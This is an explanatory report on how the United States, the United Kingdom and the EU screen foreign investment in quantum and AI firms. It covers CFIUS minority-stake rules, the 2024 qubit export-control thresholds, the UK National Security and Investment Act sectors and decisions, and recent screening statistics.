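# Foreign Investment Screening and the Acquisition of Quantum and AI Firms

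## What foreign investment screening is, and why quantum and AI firms fall under it

Foreign investment screening is the review, on security grounds, of foreign investments in a country's businesses. Officials can clear a proposed purchase, attach conditions to it or block it. If the purchase has already gone through, they can order the buyer to sell. Fifty-two economies had such a system in 2025, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. Firms that build quantum technology and artificial intelligence (AI) attract screening because armies and intelligence services want much of what they make. Many are also young companies that need more money than domestic investors will supply.

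### An invented deal

Imagine a company called Larkfield, with forty employees, that makes the electronics for operating quantum computers. It wants to build a factory. Orsino, an investment group from another country, offers the money in return for new shares. (Both are fictional.)

With 6% of the votes, Orsino would hold a portfolio investment, meaning that it hopes the shares will rise but has little say in the business. The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies that sets the standard for these statistics, describes foreign direct investment (FDI) as a lasting interest in a business abroad, with significant influence over its management. It treats 10% or more of the voting power as evidence of that interest. At 15%, Orsino is a direct investor but does not control Larkfield. Control means the ability to determine a company's general policy, which in practice takes more than half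 the votes. A shareholding too small to give control is called a minority stake.

The OECD asks statisticians to apply the 10% line strictly so that national figures stay comparable, though it concedes that a holder of 10% may have no real influence and that a smaller holder may have an effective voice. It also advises them to disregard board seats, exchanges of managers and the supply of technical information, all of which security officials have to consider. Suppose Orsino asks for only 6%, plus a seat on the board and the right to inspect Larkfield's circuit designs. A statistician would count this as a small portfolio holding, but an official worried about where the designs might end up may be more concerned by it than by a 40% stake with no access. For this reason, the United States has screened some minority stakes since 2018.

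If the deal falls under a screening law, officials will want to know who is behind Orsino, what Larkfield has that a hostile state could use, and whether the shares would give Orsino a way to get it. They may clear the deal if they find nothing to worry about, impose binding conditions, known as mitigation, or, as a last resort, block it. Under mitigation, Orsino might keep its shares, but its director would have to leave the room when the board discusses defence contracts, and none of its employees could see the designs.

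Screening covers only investment. If Orsino ordered ten of Larkfield's products instead of buying its shares, the relevant law would be export control, which requires a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or people. If Orsino hired away Larkfield's chief engineer, screening officials would have no transaction to review. The EU's rules on investment screening and export control are inconsistent in scope, according to *Quantum act* (2026), a European Parliament briefing for its members.

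### Three quantum technologies

Quantum technology is a loose name for machines that exploit the behaviour of single particles, or of small systems that act like them. Governments usually divide it into computing, communication and sensing. All three are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses.

A quantum computer processes information in qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a combination of both, and fifty qubits together can be in a combination of about a million billion values. A measurement returns only one of these values, so the programmer has to arrange the calculation so that wrong answers cancel out and right ones reinforce each other. People know how to do this for only some problems, including finding the prime factors of a very large number and the closely related discrete logarithm problem. The encryption that protects most sensitive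 messages relies on ordinary computers being unable to solve these two problems. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (Ferrazzini, 2025), a consultant's paper on quantum and defence, describes "harvest now, decrypt later", in which a state copies encrypted traffic today and stores it until a large enough quantum computer exists. A secret that must last twenty years is therefore already at risk from a machine that is ten years away. Ferrazzini, following other analysts, expected such a machine around 2035, and described the quantum computers of late 2025 as prototypes with at most a few hundred error-prone qubits. The main defence is post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand such a machine. Governments also see possible uses for quantum computers in weapons design and military logistics.

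Quantum communication sends information in the states of single particles, usually particles of light. Its main product is quantum key distribution, a way for two parties to agree on a secret encryption key. Anyone who intercepts the particles has to measure them, which disturbs them. The two parties compare a sample of what they sent and received, and discard the key if they find too many errors. A government with such a link can detect a tap on the line, so a foreign intelligence service loses a source. An attacker can still compromise the equipment at either end. Ferrazzini writes that China has gone furthest in building such networks and uses them to connect government bodies and banks.

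Quantum sensing measures physical quantities such as time, gravity and magnetic fields. All atoms of one kind are identical and respond to these quantities in known ways, so an instrument that reads the state of a cloud of atoms can be extremely precise. The most obvious military use is navigation where an enemy has jammed GPS. A submarine or aircraft can track its position with a very good clock and motion sensors, or by matching the local magnetic field to a map. Gravity sensors can reveal tunnels and buried structures. NATO's quantum strategy gives priority to navigation, timing and undersea detection. Quantum computing gets the most publicity, but in Ferrazzini's judgement it remains mainly a matter of research, while communication and sensing offer partial advantages soon.

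AI firms raise a somewhat different worry because much of their value can lie in a trained model, which is a file that someone with access can copy, and in the data and staff that produced it. UNCTAD notes in a summary of its report that screening has expanded particularly around critical technologies, sensitive data, infrastructure and strategic assets. A single AI company can easily fall into more than one of these categories.

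### What quantum and AI firms share

Officials often treat the quantum and semiconductor industries together, and there are practical reasons for this. Several kinds of quantum processor are chips, made with fabrication methods from the ordinary semiconductor industry. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association of technology companies, refers to chip supply chains that underpin both classical and quantum computing. The EU's Chips Act also funds both industries, supporting ordinary chip factories and, as the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out, giving small grants to pilot lines for quantum chips.

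A quantum chip also needs conventional equipment to work. Electronics generate the pulses that control the qubits and read out the results, and some machines need lasers or extreme cold. Rigetti, a Californian firm, cools its chips with refrigerators from Bluefors in Finland (Dugo and Sisto, 2026, *Europe's quantum edge depends on staying connected*). QuantWare, in the Netherlands, makes quantum chips for other companies to build into their machines. Seskir, Koçak and Aydinoglu (2026), in *The landscape of quantum technology companies in 2026*, identified 446 companies that moved into quantum some time after their founding, and 253 of them sell supporting technology of this sort. Whoever buys such a supplier then provides parts of its customers' machines, and those customers may include the buyer's competitors.

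Customers can rent both quantum computers and AI chips through the cloud. A chemicals company that wants to test a catalyst, for example, can book time on a quantum computer without owning one. Some firms have also moved from quantum computing to AI. Qubrid advertised quantum computing services in 2023 and now sells AI computing infrastructure. Icosa Computing began with quantum algorithms and now develops AI tools. Such firms bring their research staff and software skills with them. An official who clears an investment in a quantum company may find a few years later that the investor owns part of an AI company.

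The industries also share defence customers, and quantum firms have moved into defence quickly. Seskir and colleagues examined 1,092 companies founded with a quantum focus and compared the earliest activity they could document with the latest. The share involved in AI rose from 31.5% to 44.2%, and the share involved in defence rose from 8.0% to 38.2%. They checked samples of the current labels by hand and confirmed 92% of the positive AI labels and 97% of the positive defence labels. They did not check the historical labels in the same way, so the earlier shares are less certain. The defence category is also broad, since it includes any company that has taken part in a defence programme or advertised a military application. Even so, a company with no military business at its founding may well have some by the time it seeks a large foreign investor.

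### The quantum industry in 2026

Seskir and colleagues found 935 active companies founded with a quantum focus, in 72 countries and jurisdictions. The United States had 189, China 100, Germany 81, the United Kingdom 70 and Canada 58. The EU as a whole had 263. Their previous survey, in 2022, found 441 companies in 42 countries, but part of the increase comes from a wider search, which drew on 135 sources. Even so, the industry is growing, since 146 of the companies in the new survey were founded in 2025, more than in any earlier year.

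Most of these firms do not build quantum computers. Software and applications are the largest field, with 250 companies, and suppliers and service businesses make up almost another third. China is an exception, with nearly three quarters of its companies in computing hardware, communication or sensing. Takeovers have been uncommon so far, with 40 of the 1,092 companies in the full record having merged or been acquired. Larger deals have begun to appear, and in October 2026 Intel agreed to pay about $1.9 billion for Classiq, an Israeli quantum software company. But outsiders still usually acquire an interest in a quantum firm by investing in a funding round, so the treatment of minority stakes is especially important.

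Estimates of investment in quantum firms vary widely. QED-C, an American industry consortium, counted $4.9 billion of venture capital in 2025, more than double the previous record, according to The Quantum Insider's *Top Quantum Computing Investors in 2026* (2026). A chart in McKinsey's *Quantum investment surge* puts private investment in quantum start-ups that year at about $12.3 billion. Most of the gap is probably due to definitions, because McKinsey includes money from capital markets as well as from venture funds. Preqin's *National initiatives push quantum investing to the next level* puts venture deals from 2017 to June 2026 at $21.7 billion, with $10.5 billion of that since the start of 2025, nearly as much as in the previous eight years. The jump is steeper in McKinsey's chart, where investment in 2025 exceeds the total for 2019 to 2024.

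It is harder to establish how much of the industry foreigners own, because Seskir and colleagues assigned each company to one country and did not record its shareholders. Other evidence shows fairly clearly that European firms struggle to raise large sums at home. Dugo and Sisto report that they attract about as much seed money as American firms and slightly more early-stage equity ($2.3 billion against $2.0 billion). But in late-stage rounds the American total is five times the European one, and on public markets it is roughly thirty times larger. Europe has few venture funds able to lead a round above €100 million, according to an industry report cited in Science|Business' *Europe's quantum tech companies need more users, say funding experts*, so companies look elsewhere. Of the eleven quantum companies that Seskir and colleagues found with a market value above $500 million, nine trade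 on North American exchanges, including the European firms IQM and Pasqal. These listings show where the money is, but a company listed in New York does not necessarily have an American owner, since thousands of small shareholders may hold its stock.

The European Commission wants to change this. In November 2026 it proposed a Quantum Act and, as Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026) reported, began preparing a public fund to take equity in quantum and other strategic firms. The proposal contains no fixed budget for quantum, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to approve it. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* that the act would also bar companies under non-EU control from public quantum contracts. A European start-up that sold a majority stake to an American buyer could then lose government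 customers at home, even if the screening authority had cleared the sale.

### How screening began and spread

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the oldest of the relevant bodies, is a group of government departments under the Treasury. President Gerald Ford created it in 1975, when oil-exporting countries were investing their new wealth in America. According to a Treasury memorandum cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2017), its purpose was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions", so CFIUS began partly as a way to keep the country open to foreign money. It studied investments and gave advice, and it attracted little notice for years.

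Congress gave the president the power to block foreign takeovers in 1988, after Fujitsu, of Japan, tried to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. Under the Exon–Florio amendment, the president may stop a takeover on credible evidence that the new owner might act to impair national security. Two years later, President George H. W. Bush used the power to make a Chinese state aerospace company give up Mamco, a manufacturer in Seattle. The case that prompted the law involved computer chips and a buyer from an allied country, so the argument over whether allied capital is safe dates back to 1988 too.

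Congress wrote CFIUS into law in 2007 and expanded its powers in 2018, mainly out of concern about Chinese investment in technology companies. Screening also spread in other countries. UNCTAD counted 21 economies with a screening system in 2016. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, citing an earlier UNCTAD survey, reported that 37 countries screened investment on security grounds by 2022. The number had reached 52 by 2025, when countries including Ireland, Switzerland and Greece adopted new systems or brought them into effect. Developed countries introduced all of that year's new security-screening measures. Some governments also screen outbound investment, limiting what their own investors may fund abroad. In 2025 the EU asked its member states to monitor outward investment in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology more closely.

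Governments still rarely block investments. In the countries for which UNCTAD has figures, they rejected 60 of 9,503 screened projects and modified or put conditions on another 221. Fifty of the 60 rejections were in Moldova, which applies its law retroactively to existing investments. Elsewhere, the rejection rate was about one in a thousand. These figures exclude investors who withdrew or never tried, and UNCTAD thinks screening's discouraging effect may be larger than its direct one.

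### Four positions

People who agree that some screening is necessary disagree about its aim. Some think the danger comes from particular buyers, so governments should block investors tied to rival states and leave most others alone. Others think a country should keep quantum capability at home whoever the buyer is. Pajot (2026) takes a similar view, warning of a gradual takeover of European quantum technology by American as well as Chinese rivals. Supporters of allied investment would instead let in capital from allied countries, because firms that cannot raise enough at home will otherwise stay small or leave. Advocates of open research would keep scientific exchange as free as possible, arguing that no country has all the people and components it needs.

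Much of the disagreement over screening is about facts, such as how much it costs in failed deals and lost investment. Another disputed question is whether owning part of a company gives a rival state technology that it could not get by buying products, hiring engineers, reading published papers or stealing. If it seldom does, the case for excluding particular investors is much weaker. A third is how soon quantum firms will matter to code-breaking, AI and computing in general. A government that expects a code-breaking machine within a few years can justify costs that would look excessive if the machine were decades away.

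## How the United States reviews foreign investment in quantum and AI firms

Until 2018, CFIUS could review an investment only if it might give a foreigner control of an American business. A foreign fund could avoid review by taking a minority stake, even one that came with a board seat and regular reports from the laboratory. Congress closed this gap with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which took full effect in February 2020.

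### Which minority stakes CFIUS can review

CFIUS can still review any foreign purchase that gives control, whatever the business does. Under FIRRMA it can also review a smaller stake in a business that works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the stake brings at least one of these rights:

- access to important technical information that the company has not made public;
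- a seat on the board, a right to observe its meetings, or a right to nominate someone for either role;
- a part in decisions about the critical technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares.

CFIUS reviews have no minimum ownership percentage. In one example from eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the government's online text of the filing rule, CFIUS can review a 4% stake whose holder may send an observer to board meetings. An observer has no vote but usually reads the same papers and hears the same presentations as the directors. CFIUS cannot review a 9% stake that carries none of the listed rights, so a company and its investor can sometimes avoid a review by dropping the observer seat. The National Law Review warns quantum start-ups that joint ventures and even some licensing arrangements can also give CFIUS jurisdiction.

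### How export controls pick out the firms

The investment rules define critical technologies by the lists the government already keeps for export control, which CFIUS describes as the most reliable and accurate way to identify them. These lists include weapons, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and many dual-use goods. When the Department of Commerce adds a product for reasons of national security or regional stability, every American company that makes it becomes a critical-technology business, without any change to the investment rules.

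This happened to much of the quantum hardware industry in September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, set thresholds for quantum computers in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). The thresholds are based on the number of physical qubits and the average error of the C-NOT gate. Physical qubits are the qubits in the hardware, before error correction combines many of them into a single more reliable one. The C-NOT gate is a basic operation that flips one qubit depending on the state of another.

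| Physical qubits | Highest average C-NOT error at which the control applies |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | any error rate |

The control covers a 150-qubit machine that makes one error in a thousand operations, but not a 60-qubit machine with the same error rate. The Bureau reasoned that a small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to scale up than a larger one with poor qubits, and that a larger machine can tolerate more errors and still correct or reduce them. The thresholds count only qubits that the operator can fully control and connect to the others. They exclude quantum annealers, which settle gradually towards a good solution instead of running a sequence of gates.

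The rule also covers suppliers. It controls qubit chips and control electronics specially designed for the listed computers, so Larkfield, the invented company in the previous section, could be a critical-technology business without building a computer. Dilution refrigerators and other cooling systems are controlled if they provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at or below 0.1 kelvin (a tenth of a degree above absolute zero) for more than 48 hours. The Bureau also listed some electronics that operate at very low temperatures, test equipment, and purified forms of silicon and germanium.

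The software entries are narrower and mainly cover programs for developing or producing the listed hardware. They would not normally cover chemistry applications that a company writes for other people's quantum computers. Software and applications are the largest field in the survey by Seskir and colleagues, so a good part of the industry probably falls outside the 2024 controls.

### How the rules reach AI developers

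The September 2024 rule has no comparable threshold for AI models. In January 2025 the Department of Commerce issued a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful unpublished models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the control and would repeal it. CFIUS more often has jurisdiction over AI developers for other reasons.

A company that designs advanced AI chips is a critical-technology business because those chips are on the export-control list. A company whose software contains encryption can also qualify, since encryption is on the list, but an exception for many commercial encryption products often removes the duty to file. A developer with identifiable health, financial or location records on more than a million people can qualify as a sensitive-data business. A developer that fits neither category may still face a review if a foreign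 investor buys control of it, but probably not if the investor buys 5%.

The duty to file is also narrower for data businesses. It applies only when a foreign government holds a substantial interest in the investor (at least 49%) and the investor acquires a substantial interest in the business (at least 25%). Suppose a private foreign fund takes 5% and an observer seat in a company that trains AI on a large collection of medical records. CFIUS could review the stake, but the fund would not have to report it unless the company also made something on the export-control list. The same stake in a company that makes an export-controlled quantum computer would usually require a filing.

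Once CFIUS has jurisdiction over a deal, it treats quantum and AI firms more alike. A September 2022 executive order directs it to consider a deal's effect on American technological leadership, and names both AI and quantum computing.

### A case from filing to decision

The parties must first work out whether they have to file. For critical technology, this depends on whether the company would need official permission to export its technology to the investor, or to certain people in the investor's chain of ownership, according to Kelley Drye's *New Export Control Test for CFIUS Mandatory Critical Technology Filings*. That chain includes anyone who holds 25% or more of the investor, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Commerce Imposes Export Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024). The earlier test was whether the business served one of a list of industries. Parties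 that have to file must do so at least 30 days before they complete the deal.

Many parties file voluntarily because clearance gives them a safe harbour, meaning CFIUS will not reopen the case unless, for example, someone misled it or broke a condition. CFIUS can review an uncleared deal at any time. In 2025 it identified thousands of potential deals that nobody had reported. It looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

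A filing is either a short declaration or a full notice. CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration. It may then clear the deal, ask for a full notice, begin a review itself or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion on the information it has. In that last case, the parties may complete the deal, but without a safe harbour.

A notice is longer than a declaration, and the parties usually submit a draft for comments first. CFIUS then has 45 days for a review and, if needed, another 45 for an investigation, which it can extend once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If the case goes to the president, he has 15 days to decide. The median notice that went to investigation in 2025 took 91 days, not counting days when lapses in government funding stopped the clock. Lapses in late 2025 and early 2026 stopped it for more than 120 days in total. The parties can also withdraw and refile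 a notice with CFIUS's permission, which restarts the review period and gives them more time to negotiate.

During these periods, officials analyse the threat, the vulnerability and the consequence. The threat is the investor's intention and ability to do harm, so officials look at whether a foreign government controls the investor, whether it has been buying other companies in the same supply chain, and who else might put pressure on it. The vulnerability depends on whether the American business holds secret designs, supplies the armed forces or has few competitors that could replace it. The consequence is the damage to national security if the investor exploited that vulnerability. A hostile investor in a chain of bakeries would have little to exploit, but officials might still worry about a friendly investor in the only supplier of a military component if it planned to move production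 abroad.

For quantum firms, much of this analysis depends on technical judgements, such as whether a chip design would save a rival six months or five years, and whether an observer could learn enough from board papers to reproduce it. In 2025 the Treasury set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to help with such questions. In July 2026 the Treasury also launched a new CFIUS website with a risk matrix and tools for preparing a filing, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026).

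If CFIUS finds a risk that other laws do not address, it can negotiate or impose conditions to mitigate it. Some conditions prevent technology from leaving, for example by restricting the investor's access to designs, separating computer networks or requiring government approval before foreign nationals visit. Others protect supply by requiring the company to keep facilities in the United States or guarantee deliveries to the government. CFIUS may also require a security officer or director approved by the government. At the end of 2025 it was monitoring 234 sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025* (2026) attributes the fall at least partly to the government shutdown.

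When no conditions seem adequate, CFIUS can refer the case to the president, who alone can prohibit a deal or order a sale. Most parties abandon the deal before that point. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui, a Chinese-owned company, to sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video-display equipment that it had bought in 2020. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) includes the case.

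### One stake and three funds

Suppose an American company has built a quantum computer with 120 physical qubits and an average C-NOT error of 0.08%. A foreign fund with no government money offers to buy 5% of the shares and wants an observer at board meetings. The computer is above the export-control threshold, so the company is a critical-technology business, and the observer seat can make even a small stake subject to review under FIRRMA. The next step depends on the fund's home country.

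A Chinese fund must file with CFIUS because the 2024 controls require a licence for every destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications for China with a presumption of denial. CFIUS would ask whether Chinese authorities could make the fund pass on what its observer learned. It might require the fund to give up the observer seat and all technical access, leaving it with an ordinary financial stake, or it might decide that no conditions were adequate. Even if CFIUS cleared the deal, the company would have to comply with export controls before showing the fund any controlled technology.

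A Japanese fund must also file with CFIUS before it can send an observer to the company's board meetings, even though the company might be able to ship an entire quantum computer to Japan without applying for a licence. In 2024 the United States created an exception that lets companies export listed items to countries with equivalent controls without applying for a licence. Cleary Trade Watch listed Japan among the eight countries eligible at the time, though eligibility varies by item. Under the filing rule, however, the parties must ignore all export-licence exceptions except a few that it names. The 2024 exception is not among them because the government last amended the rule in 2020. The rule does name an older exception for close allies, but the Bureau barred its use for these quantum computers.

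The Japanese fund would have much better prospects in the review itself and might reasonably try a declaration, but it could not count on an easier legal test. According to Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026), CFIUS's latest annual report describes no lower standard for allies and no generally available fast track, although the Treasury is testing a Known Investor Program. The firm's lawyers add that nationality matters, but the analysis still depends mainly on an investor's rights and access.

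**A British fund may not have to file.** CFIUS has no jurisdiction over minority stakes held by an "excepted investor", a category for investors with close ties to certain friendly countries. By 2022 the Treasury had named Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as excepted states, but not Japan. A British fund qualifies only if at least three quarters of its directors and board observers, and everyone holding 10% or more of it, are nationals of excepted states or the United States. If its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, investors from those countries must together own at least 80% of it. An investor from Singapore with 15% of the votes would disqualify the fund and put it in the same position as the Japanese one. A qualifying fund that bought the whole company would have no duty to file, but CFIUS could still review the purchase.

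Foreign investors can also invest in a company through an American fund. Their investment does not require a filing if only Americans manage the fund and the foreign investors have no control over it and no access to the company's technical information. If a foreign investor receives that information, its indirect stake can require a filing even if the fund's stake does not.

### What CFIUS did in 2025

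CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, up from 325 the year before. There were 207 notices and 140 declarations, and 51 of the declarations were mandatory. CFIUS cleared 92 declarations, asked for a full notice in 36 cases and reached no conclusion in 11, and the parties withdrew one. Clifford Chance calculates that the share of declarations cleared fell from 78% to 66%. CFIUS cleared 67% of all deals in the first stage, counting each deal once across notices and declarations, according to the Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025*.

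CFIUS investigated 114 of the 207 notices. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, usually because they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's conditions. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven over security concerns and three for commercial reasons. CFIUS cleared 15 notices subject to mitigation agreements, about 7% of the total. That rate halved in 2024 and fell slightly again in 2025, in keeping with the Trump administration's America First Investment Policy, which aims to reduce complex, long-running conditions.

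The president issued orders against two of the deals notified that year. Clifford Chance adds the seven that parties abandoned over security concerns and counts nine deals that CFIUS effectively stopped, or 4.3% of notices, up from 2.9% in 2024. This somewhat understates the true rate because the total includes 37 notices that parties withdrew and refiled within the year. Without them, the rate is about 5%. UNCTAD's much lower rejection rate leaves out withdrawn deals, which made up most of the American cases that failed on security grounds.

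The figures by country also need care:

| Investor's home | Notices | Declarations | Filings involving critical-technology firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 23 | 18 | 20 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 33 | 5 | 8 |
| Germany | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| France | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| Canada | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| Israel | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 11 | 10 |

China accounts for the most notices, but refilings inflate its total. When CFIUS counted each deal once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most. Chinese investors were involved in only eight of the 166 filings concerning critical-technology firms, fewer than investors from the Netherlands. Screening and export controls may have deterred most Chinese investors. Others may be taking stakes too passive to require a filing, or investing through funds in other countries. The totals are not enough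 to distinguish between these explanations, which have quite different implications for policy.

### What the published figures hide

These figures don't show how many of the 347 filings concerned quantum firms, because CFIUS sorts American businesses by standard industry codes and there is none for quantum technology. A quantum-computer maker might appear under computer equipment, which had seven filings in 2025, or under scientific research services, which had 22. A maker of quantum chips could be among the 21 under semiconductors and other electronic components. AI developers are just as hard to identify, because they may be classified as software publishers, computer-systems designers or data-processing firms.

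Other records are of limited help. The law requires CFIUS to keep the parties' information confidential, including the fact that they filed, although the president must announce his decisions. Companies sometimes disclose a review themselves, but there is no reason to think those cases are typical. CFIUS publishes examples of its conditions without linking them to particular deals, so outsiders cannot check whether a quantum firm kept its technology secure after CFIUS restricted its investor. CFIUS also did not disclose whether it imposed any penalties in 2025.

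The most important omission concerns rival governments' aims. Congress requires an annual assessment of whether any country or company has a coordinated strategy to buy American critical-technology firms. Good evidence of such a strategy would give officials reason to suspect even a small purchase that looked harmless by itself. For 2025, CFIUS reported that it could not give a meaningful unclassified summary of the intelligence agencies' conclusions.

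## How the UK, the EU, Japan and China review such deals

The United Kingdom screens domestic buyers as well as foreign ones, whereas CFIUS can review only foreign investors. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act), in force since January 2022, a British engineering group that wants to buy a British quantum start-up needs the same approval as an American or Chinese buyer. The EU, Japan and China review only foreign investors, but they differ on how large a stake triggers a review and how far up a chain of owners officials should look.

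### Notification and call-in under the NSI Act

A buyer must notify the British government before it takes more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that does certain work in one of 17 sensitive sectors. These include quantum technology, AI, defence, advanced materials and data infrastructure. A team of civil servants called the Investment Security Unit reviews the deal, and a minister decides whether to clear it or make a final order, which imposes conditions, blocks the deal or unwinds it. In July 2026 the government announced that the unit would move from the Cabinet Office to the business department, according to *UK National Security and Investment Regime*, a review of the year by the law firm Goodwin.

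If the parties complete such a deal without approval, it is void, so the buyer never legally acquired the shares. The buyer also risks a fine of £10 million or 5% of its group's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison for up to five years, according to CMS's *Navigating UK investment screening rules amidst wave of investment in quantum technologies*. A buyer that discovers its mistake can ask the government to validate the deal. Officials found 42 possible offences in the year to March 2026. They fined nobody, but made the parties show they had taken steps to prevent a repeat.

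The American rules have no minimum like the UK's 25% line. If Larkfield were British, Orsino could buy 15% and take a board seat without notifying anyone. But the government can call in a deal, which means opening a full review on its own initiative, if it reasonably suspects a risk to national security. It can do this in any sector, for up to five years after completion, and for stakes well below 25% if they give the buyer material influence over the company's policy. The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), a list that officials keep up to date, includes an order on an Emirati investor's purchase of 12.93% of Paragraf, which makes electronics from graphene.

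The call-in power also covers assets such as designs, software and licences, which buyers never have to notify. Many buyers notify voluntarily to get an answer early. Fearns, Entwisle and Murdoch (2025) write in *UK Blocks Transfer of Graphene Assets on National Security Grounds* that doing so shortens the five-year period to six months.

Once officials accept a notification, they have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full review. The review can take up to 30 more working days, which they can extend by 45, and time spent waiting for information doesn't count. Deals that ended in a final order in 2025–26 took a median of 122 working days from notification to order, or nearly six months, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26*. Buyers waited an average of 11 working days for officials to accept a mandatory notification, up from seven the year before.

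### How British law defines quantum technology and AI

The British regulations define quantum technology as a list of fields:

- quantum communications;
- quantum connectivity;
- quantum imaging, sensing, timing or navigation;
- quantum information processing, computing or simulation;
- quantum-resistant cryptography, another name for post-quantum cryptography.

Post-quantum cryptography is a surprising inclusion, since it is software that runs on ordinary computers. A company falls within the sector if it develops or produces any of these technologies in the UK. Under government guidance, "development" is broad enough to include a company that is still testing a prototype. The guidance excludes companies that only do fundamental research in quantum information science, only use other people's quantum products, or supply components for quantum systems.

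The American and British rules therefore cover different companies. The maker of a simple ten-qubit computer is in the British quantum sector but below the American export-control thresholds. The American controls may cover Larkfield's electronics, but as a component supplier the company would be outside the British quantum sector, although it might fall within another sector such as advanced materials. The British government can still call in the purchase of a component supplier and make a final order. In December 2025 it imposed conditions on the American purchase of Oxford Nanoscience, which makes dilution refrigerators.

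The regulations first define AI broadly, as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret that data in a way that approximates human cognition, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards an objective. They then limit the sector to companies that research, develop or produce AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A firm that trains cameras to recognise faces is plainly in the sector, but one that trains a language model to draft letters may not be, however capable the model is.

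Businesses have complained that the rules catch too many harmless deals, including purchases of companies that merely use AI. According to *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), the government said in March 2026 that it would narrow the AI sector to companies that create or modify AI systems and leave out most users. It also plans to move semiconductors from advanced materials to a new sector that includes computing hardware. The definition it consulted on includes chip components with "specific utility for quantum applications", so some suppliers now outside the quantum sector would have to notify under the new one.

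The government intended to bring the changes to Parliament later in 2026. In July, shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister, Mitchell and colleagues described the plans as on hold. The government expects the changes, if they go ahead, to make little difference to the number of notifications.

### British decisions in 2025–26

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, 16% more than in the previous year. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that this was almost four times as many as Germany received. Officials reviewed 1,220 notified deals and called in 54 of them, along with six deals that nobody had notified. The minister made nine final orders, down from 17. Eight imposed conditions and one blocked the deal.

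Only five of the nine orders arose from notified deals, so the power to call in unreported deals seems to matter more than its use in six cases suggests. Goodwin adds that the parties abandoned another four deals after a call-in. If security concerns ended all four, Britain stopped five deals out of more than 1,200, a far smaller share than the nine that Clifford Chance counted among 207 American notices. But the British total includes many domestic purchases and internal reorganisations that would never reach CFIUS, so comparing the two rates does little to show which government is stricter.

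The blocked deal was a joint venture to develop products for cars and batteries, planned by Versarien, a British company in financial difficulty, and Anhui Boundary Innovative Materials Technology, a Chinese firm founded in 2024. Versarien makes products from graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that is very strong and conducts electricity well. Neither firm is a quantum or AI company, and the deal was not a purchase of shares. On 20 August 2025 the minister barred the venture from acquiring or using Versarien's equipment and know-how, including anything Versarien could obtain through British universities.

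In its official notice, *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc*, the UK government identifies a risk to the security of know-how about graphene with dual-use applications. Fearns and colleagues write that the government thought the safeguards offered by the companies were inadequate, and that Versarien's finances do not appear to have influenced the decision. The government later revoked its prohibition because the companies had given up the venture.

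The figures by origin show how often officials took a closer look at each group of buyers:

| Buyer linked to | Share of accepted notifications | Share of call-ins | Final orders (of nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 72% | 52% | 5 (56%) |
| United States | 28% | 23% | 2 (22%) |
| China | 2% | 30% | 3 (33%) |

German buyers, with 4% of notifications, were also linked to two orders. The columns add up to more than the total because one deal can have links to several countries. A British buyer may also have foreign owners. For example, QD Oxford UK Limited, which bought Oxford Nanoscience, belongs to an American group.

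Deals with Chinese links are far more likely to be called in for a full review than deals with American buyers. The percentages imply about 18 call-ins of deals with Chinese links, against only about 25 notifications. For American buyers the figures are about 14 and 340. These are not exact rates, because some of the called-in deals were never notified, but that cannot explain so wide a gap. Chinese buyers may choose more sensitive targets, and the published totals do not allow anyone to separate that effect from the effect of the buyer's origin. Clifford Chance concludes that origin is not the determining factor. British and American buyers do receive final orders, and both quantum orders of 2025, including the one on IonQ's purchase of Oxford Ionics, imposed conditions on American buyers.

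### What EU law will require from 2028

The EU has no equivalent of CFIUS. Its current law, from 2019, lets member states and the European Commission exchange information about foreign investments but does not require any state to screen them. An investor that expected problems with screening in one country could buy a company in another country without screening and use it to reach the rest of the EU market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), or EU Screening Regulation, replaces that law on 17 January 2028. Every member state must then have a screening system and require advance approval for investments in certain kinds of company.

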